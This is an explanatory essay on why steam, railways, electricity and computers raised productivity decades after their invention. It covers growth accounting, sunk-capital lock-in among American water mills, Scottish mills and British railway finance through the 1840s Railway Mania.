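# Why steam, railways, electricity and computers changed society later than expected: the role of capital, infrastructure and reorganisation

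## What a general-purpose technology is and how a delay is measured

Steam engines, railways, electricity and computers each changed how people work, travel and live, but much of the change came decades after the first working machines. Economists call them general-purpose technologies because they have uses across many industries, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Electricity is the usual example of the delay. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. In 1899, electric motors still supplied only about 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. Steam engines provided around 80 percent at the turn of the century, according to Devine's *An Historical Perspective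 on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*.

Historians have offered several reasons for these delays. Somebody had to raise the money for power stations and railway lines, owners of older machinery had little reason to scrap it, and managers had to learn to run a factory or an office differently. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) found in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that steam, electricity and computing all had large effects on productivity, though those of steam and electricity came after a substantial lag. Kishtainy (2025) draws on the same history in *A New Industrial Revolution?* to argue that artificial intelligence will need time and a broad reorganisation of the economy before it has its full effect.

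### Definition and criteria

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a 1995 paper. They describe these technologies as enabling ones, which open up opportunities and leave users to work out the solutions (quoted in David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*). A factory that bought electric motors could save energy, and its engineers could also design a more efficient building around them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call this innovational complementarity, meaning that research in the adopting industry becomes more productive when the general technology improves. Some delay is close to inevitable on this definition, since adopters must make their own inventions before those inventions can raise output.

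In 1998 Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw set out four criteria. A general-purpose technology must

1. leave wide scope for improvement after it first appears;
2. serve a broad range of uses;
3. fit into many different products and production processes;
4. work strongly together with other technologies, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

How many different jobs a technology does and how many products it goes into are separate tests. A screw goes into a huge number of products but does much the same job in all of them, whereas electricity lights rooms, heats furnaces and turns machines.

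Lipsey and his co-authors used these criteria to identify the water wheel, steam, electricity, the internal combustion engine, railways, motor vehicles, lasers and the internet as general-purpose technologies. They also included ways of organising work, such as the factory system and mass production. Nathan Rosenberg, a historian of technology, proposed chemical engineering as another. David and Wright worried that the concept "may be getting out of hand", because history may be too short to contain so many separate revolutions. They suggested that some items on the list are branches of a deeper invention, and in their account of American industry they treat the moving assembly line as a branch of electrification.

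The list of criteria has also grown. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, give six characteristics, including that the technology has no close substitute and that it helps to transform economic, social and political life. They include the criterion about substitutes in response to a jibe from the economic historian Alexander Field, who pointed out that a felt-tipped pen is general-purpose too. Field also asked whether the histories of steam, electricity and computers are similar enough to put them in one category. Bekar and colleagues reply that all three have the six characteristics and that the category is useful in models of growth. This answer is more useful to theorists than to historians, because technologies can share all six characteristics and still have spread slowly for different reasons.

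Whether railways count as a general-purpose technology depends on the definition. They do one thing, transport, for nearly every industry, so they qualify if the definition requires wide use across the economy, as Bekar and colleagues prefer, but not if it requires many uses.

Some economists include a lasting effect on the whole economy in the definition of a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues object that this definition leaves no room to ask whether, or when, such an effect followed. Their counterexample is the laser, which astronomers, shops and hospitals all use, but which caused no great upheaval because it fitted into the existing economy. They also point out that a productivity slump followed by a surge was inevitable only in the early theoretical models, and that the modellers had chosen assumptions to produce that pattern. A few decades of weak productivity growth are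 therefore poor evidence that a general-purpose technology is about to raise productivity growth.

### Delay after invention and delay against forecast

People who say that a technology was slow to change society may mean that a long time passed between its invention and its measurable effect. To show this, a historian needs a start date, a record of diffusion (the share of possible users who had adopted the technology by each date), and an estimate of its effect on output or daily life that excludes the effects of other changes.

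A delay may also mean that the effect came later than people had predicted. Establishing this requires a dated forecast, by a known person, of something that was later measured. The forecaster's role and motives also matter, since a promoter selling shares and an engineer advising a government had different reasons to name an early date.

A technology can affect the economy later than forecast but still soon after its invention. The economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and economists puzzled over the mismatch for years. Crafts, in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared computing with steam and electricity and found that computing's contribution to growth was already relatively large before 1995. In his view, the puzzle is why economists had expected a larger effect sooner.

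The length of a delay after invention also depends on the dates a writer picks. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) put the lag between James Watt's steam engine and its main effect on British productivity at about 80 years, while the published version (Crafts 2004) put it at about 100. Watt patented his engine in 1769, and in the 2003 tables steam made its largest contribution between 1850 and 1870, so the two lags probably run to the start and end of that period.

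Estimates of the delay vary more widely for electricity. Crafts counts about 40 years from the first commercial generating stations to the main boost to American growth, which puts the boost at around 1920. Devine counts 45 years from the first electric motor in a factory to 1929, when motors made up over three-quarters of the capacity driving machinery. Other writers start in 1867, with the practical dynamo, or in 1894, which makes the delay to 1920 more than 50 years or fewer than 30. Bekar and colleagues doubt that any single date is right, because a technology is a growing body of knowledge. In their view, the computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 but clearly was one in 1990. A comparison between two technologies is fair only if both counts start from the same kind of event, such as the first commercial sale.

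Delays of the same length can have different causes. David and Wright noted that computers spread through American business in the late twentieth century at almost the same rate as electric motors had spread through factories between 1899 and 1914. They warned that such a match is more likely to be a coincidence than a sign of a common mechanism.

### Growth accounting

The standard way to estimate a technology's effect on output is growth accounting, which divides economic growth among its sources. It starts from a simple description of production,

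Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is hours of labour, and A is the efficiency with which the economy combines them. The exponent a is capital's share of national income. Rewriting the formula in growth rates, and subtracting the growth of hours from both sides, gives

growth of output per hour = capital share × growth of capital per hour + TFP growth

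Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Its growth is the part of output growth that the growth of inputs does not explain. Capital deepening is a rise in capital per hour of work, and its contribution is capital's share multiplied by the growth of capital per hour.

To study one technology, economists split capital into kinds and weight each kind by its share of income, because a firm in a competitive market pays roughly as much for a machine as the machine adds to output. If steam engines earn their owners 1 percent of national income, 1 percent more steam engines should raise national output by about 0.01 percent.

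A small stock of machines therefore adds little to economic growth, however fast the stock grows. Suppose a type of machine earns 1 percent of national income and its stock per hour worked grows by 20 percent a year, which is very fast by historical standards. It contributes 0.01 × 20, or 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, which statisticians could easily miss. With a 5 percent share, the same growth in the stock would contribute 1 percentage point. Reaching a large share also takes time. A share that starts at 0.1 percent of income and rises by a tenth every year takes 41 years to reach 5 percent.

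Britain's railways followed this pattern. In Crafts's estimates, railway capital per worker grew by 22.8 percent a year between 1830 and 1850, but railway profits were only 0.6 percent of national income, so capital deepening added just 0.14 percentage points to annual growth. Over the next twenty years, growth in railway capital per worker slowed to 5.9 percent a year, but the profit share rose to 2.1 percent, so the contribution barely changed, at 0.12 points. By this measure, part of any delay occurs because profits from a new technology start as a small share of national income, even if bankers and managers are quick to adopt it.

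Growth accounting has limits that matter for explaining the delay. Crafts notes that it measures how much of past growth came through a technology, but cannot show how much slower growth would have been without that technology. Without railway shares to buy, for example, investors would have put some of their money into something else. His figures also exclude spillovers, the gains that other firms make from a technology without paying its suppliers for them. If a manufacturer rearranges a factory around electric motors and output rises, the gain is counted in general TFP growth and cannot be separated from the effects of better management or schooling, so the method is weakest at measuring reorganisation. Official statistics also leave out much of the spending on new skills and procedures, which causes a further distortion that economists call the productivity J-curve.

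Even the growth of the stock depends on how statisticians count it. Crafts counts steam engines by horsepower. American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality, so a faster machine at the same price counted as a price cut. British statisticians kept to older methods, and between 1979 and 1989 the American price series fell 7.3 percentage points a year faster than the British one. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.1 percentage points to the annual contribution of computer capital in the United States. This is small compared with computing's total contribution, but as large as the whole contribution of some earlier technologies.

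### When an owner replaces working machinery

National figures are the sum of many decisions by the owners of mills, mines and offices. Each owner already had working machinery and had to decide whether to scrap it.

What the owner paid for the old plant should not affect the choice. It is a sunk cost, money that selling the asset cannot recover. *Replacement Analysis*, a set of course notes in engineering economics, gives the rule that only future costs count: the cost of running the old machine for another year, against what a replacement would cost over its life. For the old plant, then, the owner counts running costs alone. For the new plant the owner counts running costs and also the annual capital cost, meaning interest and depreciation, because that money is still unspent. If both plants make the same goods and the old one has no resale value, the owner should scrap it only when

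running cost of new plant + annual capital cost of new plant < running cost of old plant

Some invented numbers show how the rule works.

| Choice | Running cost per year | Capital cost per year | Cost that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old plant | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Buy the new plant | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Buy the new plant once power is cheaper | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Newcomer buys an old-style plant | 90 | 25 | 115 |

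The old plant costs 90 a year to run. A new plant would cost only 60 to run, but its purchase price adds 40 a year, so the owner keeps the old one. Cheaper power then cuts the new plant's running cost to 45, which brings its total to 85, and the owner scraps the old plant. A newcomer would have chosen the new kind from the start, because an old-style plant would cost 115 a year including its purchase price, compared with 100 for the new one.

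The newcomer buys the new design as soon as its running cost is below 75, while the established owner waits until it is below 50. Between those figures they make opposite choices, and both are right. Economists call the established owner's position lock-in. It need not be wasteful, since the old plant uses fewer resources from now on than its replacement would. Lock-in ends when the old plant wears out, because its owner then faces the same prices as the newcomer and makes the same choice.

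Competition leads to the same threshold. Suppose newcomers can sell a year's output for 100, which just covers their costs. The old plant costs 90 a year to run, so it still earns 10 and its owner keeps it open. Once the newcomers' costs and the price fall to 85, the old plant loses 5 a year and has to close, whether or not its owner can afford a new one. *Endogenous Growth Theory in a Vintage Capital Model* (Bardhan and Priale, 1996) builds a theory of growth on a condition of this type, in which firms scrap a machine when its operators' wages use up the whole value of what it makes.

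Higher wages can therefore lead an owner to replace a plant, just as cheaper power can. Suppose wages make up 60 of the old plant's original running cost of 90 and 30 of the new plant's original 60. If wages rise by half, the old plant costs 120 to run and the new one costs 115 in total, so the owner switches even though power is no cheaper. Bardhan and Priale quote the economist Wilfred Salter, who observed in 1960 that the best British factories were about as productive as the best American ones, but that Britain had a much longer tail of outdated plants. Salter thought this was consistent with higher American wages, which made old equipment unprofitable sooner. The date when owners replaced their machinery therefore does not show which price led them to do so.

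David and Wright attribute much of the slow electrification of American factories before the 1920s to the fact that replacing plant that still worked was unprofitable. Japan's factories, which started later, passed through the age of steam much faster than American or British ones. A latecomer has less old plant to replace, but it can also adopt technology that others have already debugged, an advantage David and Wright stress in the case of Britain. A latecomer's speed is therefore weak evidence about sunk capital unless the historian can separate the two effects.

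### Four possible brakes

Four brakes might have held a technology back after it worked, and each would leave a different mark in the record.

Finance is the most familiar explanation for the delay. Builders with sound plans may have failed to raise the money, or raised it only at a ruinous cost. If so, construction should have varied with interest rates and investor confidence, and archives should contain records of projects that would have been profitable but that nobody would fund.

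A user gains little from a shared network until somebody else has built the lines, tracks or stations. A factory owner could not buy power from a utility until its lines reached the town. When the network arrives, adoption should jump among users who had shown little interest before.

If sunk capital caused the delay, new firms and young industries should have adopted the technology well before old ones that faced the same prices.

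Reorganisation is the hardest cause of delay to observe. Firms have already bought the machine, but the gains come only after they change the building, the jobs or the paperwork. The signs are a gap between purchase and benefit, and different results among firms that own the same equipment but use it differently.

The causes of delay also interact. If higher interest rates in the worked example had raised the new plant's capital cost from 40 to 50 a year, its total cost after the fall in power prices would have been 95, and the owner would have kept the old plant. A historian could attribute that delay equally well to finance or to sunk capital.

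The new machine may not yet have been good enough. This simpler explanation has to be ruled out before any of the four. Crafts attributes much of steam's long delay to the early engines, which worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. For many purposes, a water wheel remained the cheaper source of power.

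## Steam power and the long survival of the water wheel

In 1830, 61 years after Watt patented his engine, British industry still drew as much power from water as from steam, and it went on adding water power for decades. American manufacturers got more horsepower from water than from steam until the 1860s. For much of this time, steam was more expensive than water. After steam became cheaper, mill owners who had already paid for a dam and a wheel still had reason to keep them. Researchers can use American census records to estimate how much this slowed the switch to steam.

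### What a mill owner had to buy

The owner of a water mill paid for a wheel and for the dam, millpond and river walls that went with it. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a study of American mills, reports that these works generally cost more than the wheel. Some owners also had to buy the right to use the water. After that the water cost little, but a dry summer could stop the wheel, and an owner who wanted more power than the site offered had to enlarge the works at rising expense.

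A steam mill needed an engine, a boiler and somebody to install them. It could run all year wherever its owner could get fuel, but overhead was a drawback. Even a small steam mill employed a full-time engineer and fireman, and it burned a fairly constant amount of fuel because the crew kept the engine going all day. In 1825, American government commissioners planning an armory observed that neither the price of an engine nor its yearly expense fell in proportion to its size.

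Hornbeck and colleagues estimated typical costs by fitting an economic model to the census records.

| Cost to a typical American mill, in 1850 dollars | Water | Steam |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the power source in 1830 | 433 | 1,029 |
| Buying it in 1850 | 433 | 583 |
| Buying it once steam had stopped getting cheaper | 433 | 219 |
| Fixed running costs per year | 269 | 757 |

The model's ranking is more reliable than its dollar amounts. Sources from the 1840s give $2,500 as the price of a 20-horsepower engine with its boiler, far above the model's figure. An 1888 survey put fixed running costs at about $20 a year per horsepower for steam and $10 for water, a smaller gap than the model's.

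In return, steam cut the cost of producing each extra barrel of flour or load of lumber by about 9 percent. Steam mills, unlike water mills, had to buy coal, but their fuel bill barely rose with output, and a more powerful mill could process more grain or timber in an hour. A water mill near the limit of its stream could expand only by rebuilding. Water mills that switched to steam increased their horsepower by more than half, compared with 7 percent for those that stayed with water.

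Steam therefore suited large mills. In the model, a steam mill's fixed running costs were $488 a year higher than a water mill's. A saving of 9 percent covers that difference only when the mill's other production costs reach about $5,400 a year, but the median mill in 1850 had sales of about $2,500. This rough calculation ignores the extra customers that a cheaper producer could attract, and some small mills did use steam. Steam mills were also more likely to close, although they were larger on average. Of those working in 1850, 14 percent were still in business in 1860, compared with 21 percent of water mills.

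### From Watt's engine to high-pressure steam

Before Watt, British mines pumped out water with engines of Thomas Newcomen's design, which burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (the work of one horsepower for one hour). Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds. High-pressure steam cut this to 5 pounds in the mid-nineteenth century, and very high pressure cut it to 2 pounds in the early twentieth. Crafts gives the horsepower in use in Britain and the annual cost of a horsepower in a textile mill near cheap coal.

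| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 (Newcomen engine at a mine) |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (in 1910) |

The yearly cost of a horsepower of steam power was the same in 1830 as in 1800. Engineers in Cornwall were already using high-pressure steam in the tin mines, because coal there was very expensive. Lancashire's mill owners had cheap coal and needed reliable power, and the Cornish engine would have added to their fixed costs, so they did without it. High pressure became profitable in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. After 1850, advances in the theory of heat explained why high pressure saved coal, and engineers put far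 more effort into raising the pressure. The yearly cost of a horsepower fell by a third between 1830 and 1850 and by another 40 percent by 1870.

An owner who kept a water wheel in 1830 was therefore often choosing the cheaper source of power, which explains the choice without sunk capital or tight credit. In most of the United States, steam did not become cheaper than water for manufacturers until the 1850s.

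Steam also spread slowly in shipping. A steamship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous power in 1838, but engines of that time burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, and on long voyages the coal took up space needed for cargo. By 1870 consumption had fallen to about a quarter of that, and a steamer could profitably travel some 3,500 miles. Steam voyages from Britain to the Far East became viable by the 1890s.

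### Steam's contribution to British growth

Crafts estimated steam's contribution to growth by applying growth accounting separately to stationary engines, railways and steamships. Besides capital deepening, he counted improvements in stationary engines, multiplying the fall in the yearly cost of a horsepower by the horsepower in use. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost fell by £3.90 per horsepower in constant prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, this saved £37.7 million a year, or 1.8 percent of GDP, equivalent to about 0.05 percentage points of annual growth over the forty years.

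| Percentage points added to yearly growth in output per worker | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Before 1830 steam added at most 0.02 percentage points a year to growth, while total output grew by about 1.7 percent a year. Engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the capital stock in 1830. Steam's contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, when railways supplied almost two-thirds of it. Stationary engines never added more than 0.14 percentage points a year, and they added the most in the final period, over a century after Watt's patent. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

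Crafts thinks the spillovers missing from these figures were negligible before 1850, because inventors had originally developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Spillovers were probably larger afterwards, when engines that delivered power more smoothly, such as the American Corliss, helped factories grow and cluster together. Counting them would therefore raise the later figures more than the early ones, so the timing of steam's effect is more certain than its size.

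### New mills and old mills in the United States

National totals cannot show which owners were slow to adopt steam, but Hornbeck and colleagues followed individual mills. They transcribed the surviving manuscripts of the American manufacturing censuses of 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880. This gave them about 80,000 records of lumber and flour mills in 689 counties, each covering one mill in one census year. They matched mills from one census to the next by details such as name, products and location.

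Milling is a good industry for studying the effect of sunk capital because a mill owner who switched to steam had little to reorganise. Steam and water both turned a shaft, so a mill could change its source of power and keep its machinery, suppliers and customers. Flour spoiled and lumber was expensive to move, so most mills sold locally. Steam and water mills in the same county therefore competed directly.

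Some counties had much better streams for waterpower than others. The researchers calculated each county's waterpower potential by multiplying the flow of its rivers by the height they fall, leaving out rivers too wide to dam. They compared counties with similar total water flow, terrain, transport and access to coal. A county with one standard deviation less waterpower had 65 percent fewer water mills in 1850, and the share of its mills that used steam was 9 percentage points higher. Over the next decade that share rose by 7 percentage points more than elsewhere, while the number of mills and their revenue each grew by over 20 percent more. By the 1870s the gap in steam use had stopped widening.

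Steam is a better buy wherever water is expensive, so this does not prove lock-in. The difference between new and existing mills is stronger evidence of it. In 1860, 29 percent of the mills that had opened since the previous census used steam, while only 8 percent of surviving mills that had used water ten years earlier had switched. By 1880 the shares were about 47 percent for new mills and 12 percent for existing ones. New mills were about four times as likely to use steam, even though existing mills tended to be larger and so had more to gain from it.

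Local histories suggest that owners most often switched to steam because their business had outgrown its stream or they had lost their water rights. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, the Luckenbach brothers found their creek too weak for their growing business, and they installed steam engines in 1877, after a fire had destroyed the original mill. An owner rebuilding after a fire has to choose equipment much as a newcomer would.

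Only 2 percent of the mills working in 1880 had existed in 1850, so the dams of the 1840s cannot by themselves explain slow adoption in the 1870s. This figure depends on how the researchers matched mills over time. Many mills switched to steam when they changed hands, as the Canal Mill in Erie, Pennsylvania, did in 1865. If a buyer also changed the name, the researchers may have counted a converted mill as a new one, which would exaggerate both the turnover and the gap between new and old mills. Hornbeck and colleagues argue that sales of old mills would generally narrow the gap, because the buyer of a working dam also has a reason to use it.

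### Recurring lock-in

Rapid turnover should have ended lock-in quickly. It did not, because many newcomers chose water.

Hornbeck and colleagues explain this with a three-period model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose steam saves a mill $10 on every $100 of output. Waterworks cost $50 a year in interest and depreciation. Steam costs $150 a year when it first appears and $110 later. Under the replacement rule, only a newcomer counts the cost of the waterworks.

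| Period | New mill chooses steam if yearly output is above | Mill with a wheel switches if yearly output is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only water is available | – | – |
| 2. Steam arrives | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| 3. Steam gets cheaper | $600 | $1,100 |

Every mill uses water in the first period. In the second, a new mill with an output of $800 still builds a dam, because steam would save it $80 a year but cost $100 more. In the third, a new mill of the same size chooses steam, but the mill that opened one period earlier keeps its wheel, because switching would save it $80 and cost $110. That mill is locked in even though steam was available when it opened, and its owner would have made the same choice even knowing that the price of steam would fall. By the third period, every mill from the first may have closed.

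A mill can also become locked into water power as it grows. A mill that opens in the third period with an output of $500 chooses water. If its output then doubles to $1,000, it keeps its wheel, although a new mill of that size would choose steam. It switches only once output passes $1,100. New cases of lock-in therefore arise even after steam has stopped getting cheaper. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that lock-in affected a third of the mills that would otherwise have used steam in 1850, and that it would still affect a sixth in the long run.

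### The length and cost of the delay

The researchers infer from the gap between new and existing mills that switching to steam cost a mill just over two months' revenue. Sunk investment in waterworks made up 93 percent of this cost. The rest, including conversion work, difficulty in borrowing and reluctance to switch, came to 1.4 percent of a year's revenue.

The comparison between new and old mills is poorly suited to detecting whether a lack of finance was a major obstacle, though the result seems to suggest it was not. If a shortage of credit kept both new and old mills from buying engines, it would not widen the gap between them. The split also assumes that an owner could recover nothing from old waterworks. Individual cases varied. Frederick Graue spent three years converting his mill near Chicago, while the Hardesty brothers of Ohio borrowed to buy an engine and closed a few years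 later, possibly because of the debt.

In Hornbeck and colleagues' model, steam reaches 30 percent of mills by 1854 if switching from water is free, and in 1877 if switching is impossible. Census records show steam's share rising from about 25 percent of mills in 1860 to 32 percent in 1870. This puts the actual date for 30 percent in the late 1860s, and the delay from switching costs at a little over ten years. *Gaining Steam* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier draft, presents the gap of more than two decades between the model's two dates as the actual delay. This appears to be an overstatement, because real mills could switch at a price.

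Keeping a water wheel usually made sense for its owner, but the researchers find that it harmed the wider economy, because steam users made one another more productive, probably by building up local knowledge of how to run and repair engines. The effect on any one mill was small, with steam about 2.5 percent more productive in a county where every mill used it than in a county where none did. But the effect drew in new mills, which lowered prices. In a simulation for 1850, spending 1 percent of milling output on buying up old waterworks produced a net gain worth 11 percent of a year's output.

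Without the spillover between steam users, the same purchase would have lost money. The researchers infer the spillover from revenue growth in counties with poor streams that the rest of their model could not explain. Any other unmeasured cause of growth in those counties would inflate the estimated spillover, so the evidence for the loss is much weaker than the evidence that existing mills were slow to switch.

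### Why low fixed costs speed adoption

High switching costs do not slow every new technology. Hornbeck and colleagues simulated two hypothetical power sources that were equally attractive in the long run, each eventually used in half of all mills. One resembled steam, with a high purchase price and a low cost per unit of output, while the other was cheap to buy but expensive per unit. Switching to either meant abandoning sunk investment.

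A new power source that was more expensive to install than the old one took 16 years to reach 47 percent of mills, while a cheaper new source passed that level in its first year. Small new mills adopted the cheaper source immediately, so those that later grew were already using it. When steam was the new source, small new mills kept adding to the number of water mills. Adoption was slow only when switching was expensive and the old technology was cheaper to install.

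The first-year result also depends on how quickly mills opened and closed. In each census after 1850, more than three-quarters of mills had opened within the previous ten years. If firms in an industry last longer, newcomers would have less influence and even a cheap technology would probably spread more slowly.

### Scottish mills that used both

In Scotland, places with many water mills became centres of steam power. Hinrichs (2026), in *Leapfrogging or Path Dependence?*, used a military survey to locate over 1,200 mills in 1755. For every six extra mills, a parish had about one extra steam engine outside the coal mines by 1800. Each extra mill was also associated with about 8 percent more population growth by 1891, and most of this advantage appeared after 1820, as steam spread. Hinrichs takes this as evidence against lock-in, the idea that investment in an old technology delays the adoption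 of a new one.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. About 62 percent of the Scottish mills survived for a century, but Hinrichs counts a mill as surviving if any mill stood within 500 metres of the old site, whoever owned it. The American study follows businesses, and several can occupy a good site in succession. The Scottish result is also about the number of engines in a parish, while the American one is about the share of mills using steam. A busy parish could have more engines and still rely heavily on water.

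Scottish and American mill owners used steam engines differently. Scottish owners often bought an engine to help the wheel through dry months, and some used it to pump water back up to the millpond. In these cases, having a dam made steam more useful. Only about 1 percent of the American mills used both water and steam in 1850. Money already spent on water power slowed the adoption of steam where an engine had to replace the wheel, but could encourage it where the two worked together.

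### What people expected at the time

Watt's business partner, Matthew Boulton, was very optimistic about steam-powered mills. In 1781 he wrote that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "steam-mill mad", according to Smiles's *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, a Victorian biography that quotes the partners' letters at length. He later called mills a "boundless" field for the engine. But Boulton had engines to sell, and in these letters he was urging a reluctant Watt to develop them.

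Watt doubted that mills would bring in much money. He asked Boulton not to seek orders from cotton mills, because so many were being built on powerful streams in the north of England that he expected the trade to be overdone. Smiles records that Watt also thought it "very possible" that the laws of nature ruled out an engine much better than the one they already had, apart from mechanical refinements. John Smeaton, a leading engineer, advised the Navy in 1781 that a steam engine could never turn a mill as regularly as flowing water, and the Navy dropped its plan for a steam flour mill.

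The Albion Mill, a large steam flour mill, opened in London in 1786. It attracted much attention until it burned down in 1791, according to *Industrial Revolution*, Adam Matthew Publications' guide to Boulton's papers. In Baltimore, Charles Gwinn built a steam mill in 1813 but soon abandoned steam because it cost too much to run. Doubts about steam lasted well into the nineteenth century. When Chauncey Knight converted his family's water mill in Monroe, New York, into the county's first steam mill, people predicted that it would fail because water was so much cheaper.

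The French physicist Sadi Carnot made the boldest prediction, writing in 1824 that steam must "some day serve as a universal motor" and replace waterfalls, animals and wind. Neither he nor Boulton gave a date, so although steam took a long time after Watt's invention to have its main effect, the delay is visible mainly in hindsight.

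## Britain's railways: what was promised, authorised and built

Railways accounted for most of steam's contribution to British growth when that contribution peaked. A railway company had nothing to sell until it had bought a long strip of land, built a line and started running trains, whereas a mill owner could keep using a water wheel while putting off buying an engine. Private investors paid for practically all of Britain's railways. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) points out in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that, at the height of construction, investors were spending more than twice as much on railways as the country spent on its armed forces.

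### From prospectus to first train

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in September 1830 and became the model for later lines. Its promoters had planned it mainly for goods. In an early prospectus they did not mention passengers as a source of income, and in a later one they expected to attract only half of the coach passengers between the two towns. When the project started, nobody had decided whether horses, locomotives or fixed engines hauling ropes would pull the wagons. Trials at Rainhill in 1829 showed that fast locomotives were practical.

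Almost all the coach passengers switched to the railway, and many other people used it too. Goods traffic fell short of expectations because the competing canal cut its charges, and canal boats could load at the Liverpool docks and unload at warehouses in Manchester. The line cost two and a half times the original estimate of £510,000. It was still profitable, and from 1835 paid dividends of 9 to 10 percent a year, according to *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012).

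Promoters of later lines followed a set procedure. They hired an engineer to survey a route and "traffic takers" to count the goods and travellers already moving along it. The traffic takers then added an allowance for new journeys the railway would encourage. The company also needed an Act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Promoters submitted their plans by 30 November, and committees heard supporters and opponents in the next session.

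Landowners could hold up even an important line. The House of Lords blocked the London and Birmingham Railway in 1832 because some noble landowners objected, but Parliament approved it a year later without opposition. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) quotes one of the company's engineers, who left readers to imagine how the directors had changed the landowners' minds.

Investors paid for their shares in instalments. The buyer of a £50 share might put down a deposit of £2. Once Parliament had authorised the railway, the company made calls for another £3 or £5 every few months, up to the full £50, and could sue anyone who refused to pay. Investors who bought shares during a few months of enthusiasm could therefore be committed to paying for years.

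Construction usually began about a year after Parliament passed a railway's Act and took several more years. The Liverpool and Manchester took four years from Act to opening, and the London and Southampton, which Parliament approved in 1834, took six. Obtaining the Act could take longer than building the line. Promoters of a railway between Edinburgh and Glasgow were estimating its revenue in 1830, but Parliament did not approve it until 1838, and trains began running in 1842.

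### The boom of the 1830s

The success of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway set off a rush of new projects. Parliament authorised 201 miles of line in 1835, 956 in 1836 and 544 in 1837, although only 338 miles were open at the end of 1835. The science writer Dionysius Lardner, a supporter of railways, expected the projects to take 15 to 20 years if companies completed them all, but they finished almost all of them in about seven. By the end of 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, linking most of England's large cities. The lines cost about £75 million, 50% more than the companies had first planned.

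Railway investment peaked in 1838 and 1839 at about 2 percent of GDP a year, according to *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010). Money was scarce, and in 1839 the Bank of England nearly closed and needed an emergency loan from the Bank of France. In January 1840, shares in a large group of companies, excluding three lines on the best routes, had a market value of £14.9 million, although investors had paid in £18.0 million. Some shareholders paid other people to take their shares to avoid further calls for capital.

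Most shareholders kept paying, partly because the law obliged them to and partly because they had already spent so much. Suppose a line will cost £100 to build and earn £3 a year. Few people would start it for a 3 percent return. But once the company has spent £60, spending the remaining £40 secures the whole £3 a year, a 7.5 percent return, so it makes sense to finish. Sunk capital therefore helped to get railways built, although it slowed the spread of steam among mill owners.

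Patient investors did well. The London and Southampton, later renamed the London and South Western, was one of the better lines. Somebody who bought one £50 share and took up every offer of new shares had paid in £95.50 by the end of 1843, because building cost more than planned and the company added a branch. The holding was then worth £172, and in the second half of 1844 it paid dividends at an annual rate of 9.7 percent. Across most of the industry, shareholders' capital earned about 5 percent in 1844, more than the 3 percent on government bonds but less than the 10 to 15 percent promoters had promised.

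The traffic forecasts were surprisingly accurate. In October 1830, a month after the Liverpool and Manchester opened, promoters of the Edinburgh and Glasgow line expected passengers to bring in £17,600 a year. By 1838 they had raised the estimate to £82,600, and in 1844–45 passengers paid £82,300. Goods brought in £35,100, less than the £41,600 forecast. Odlyzko thinks the traffic takers' method relied on several wrong assumptions that happened to cancel out.

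### The Railway Mania

In September 1843 *The Economist* wrote that most of the great lines in England already existed, but a much larger boom was about to begin. Good harvests had ended a long depression, interest rates were low and railway dividends were rising. Companies had cut their fares, and between 1843 and 1846 third-class traffic on the ten largest railways almost tripled. Promoters submitted about 800 schemes by the deadline of 30 November 1845.

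Authorised mileage, the length of line Parliament had approved, grew far faster than the railway network. The table uses Odlyzko's figures, with miles opened calculated from each year's change in the network's length.

| Year | Miles authorised | Miles opened | Railway investment (£ million) | Investment as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 105 | 4.8 | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | 104 | 5.0 | 1.0% |
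| 1845 | 2,700 | 293 | 13.1 | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 595 | 30.0 | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 909 | 43.9 | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | 1,400 | 33.1 | 5.7% |
| 1849 | – | 687 | 24.8 | 4.2% |
| 1850 | 8 | 589 | 13.1 | 2.5% |

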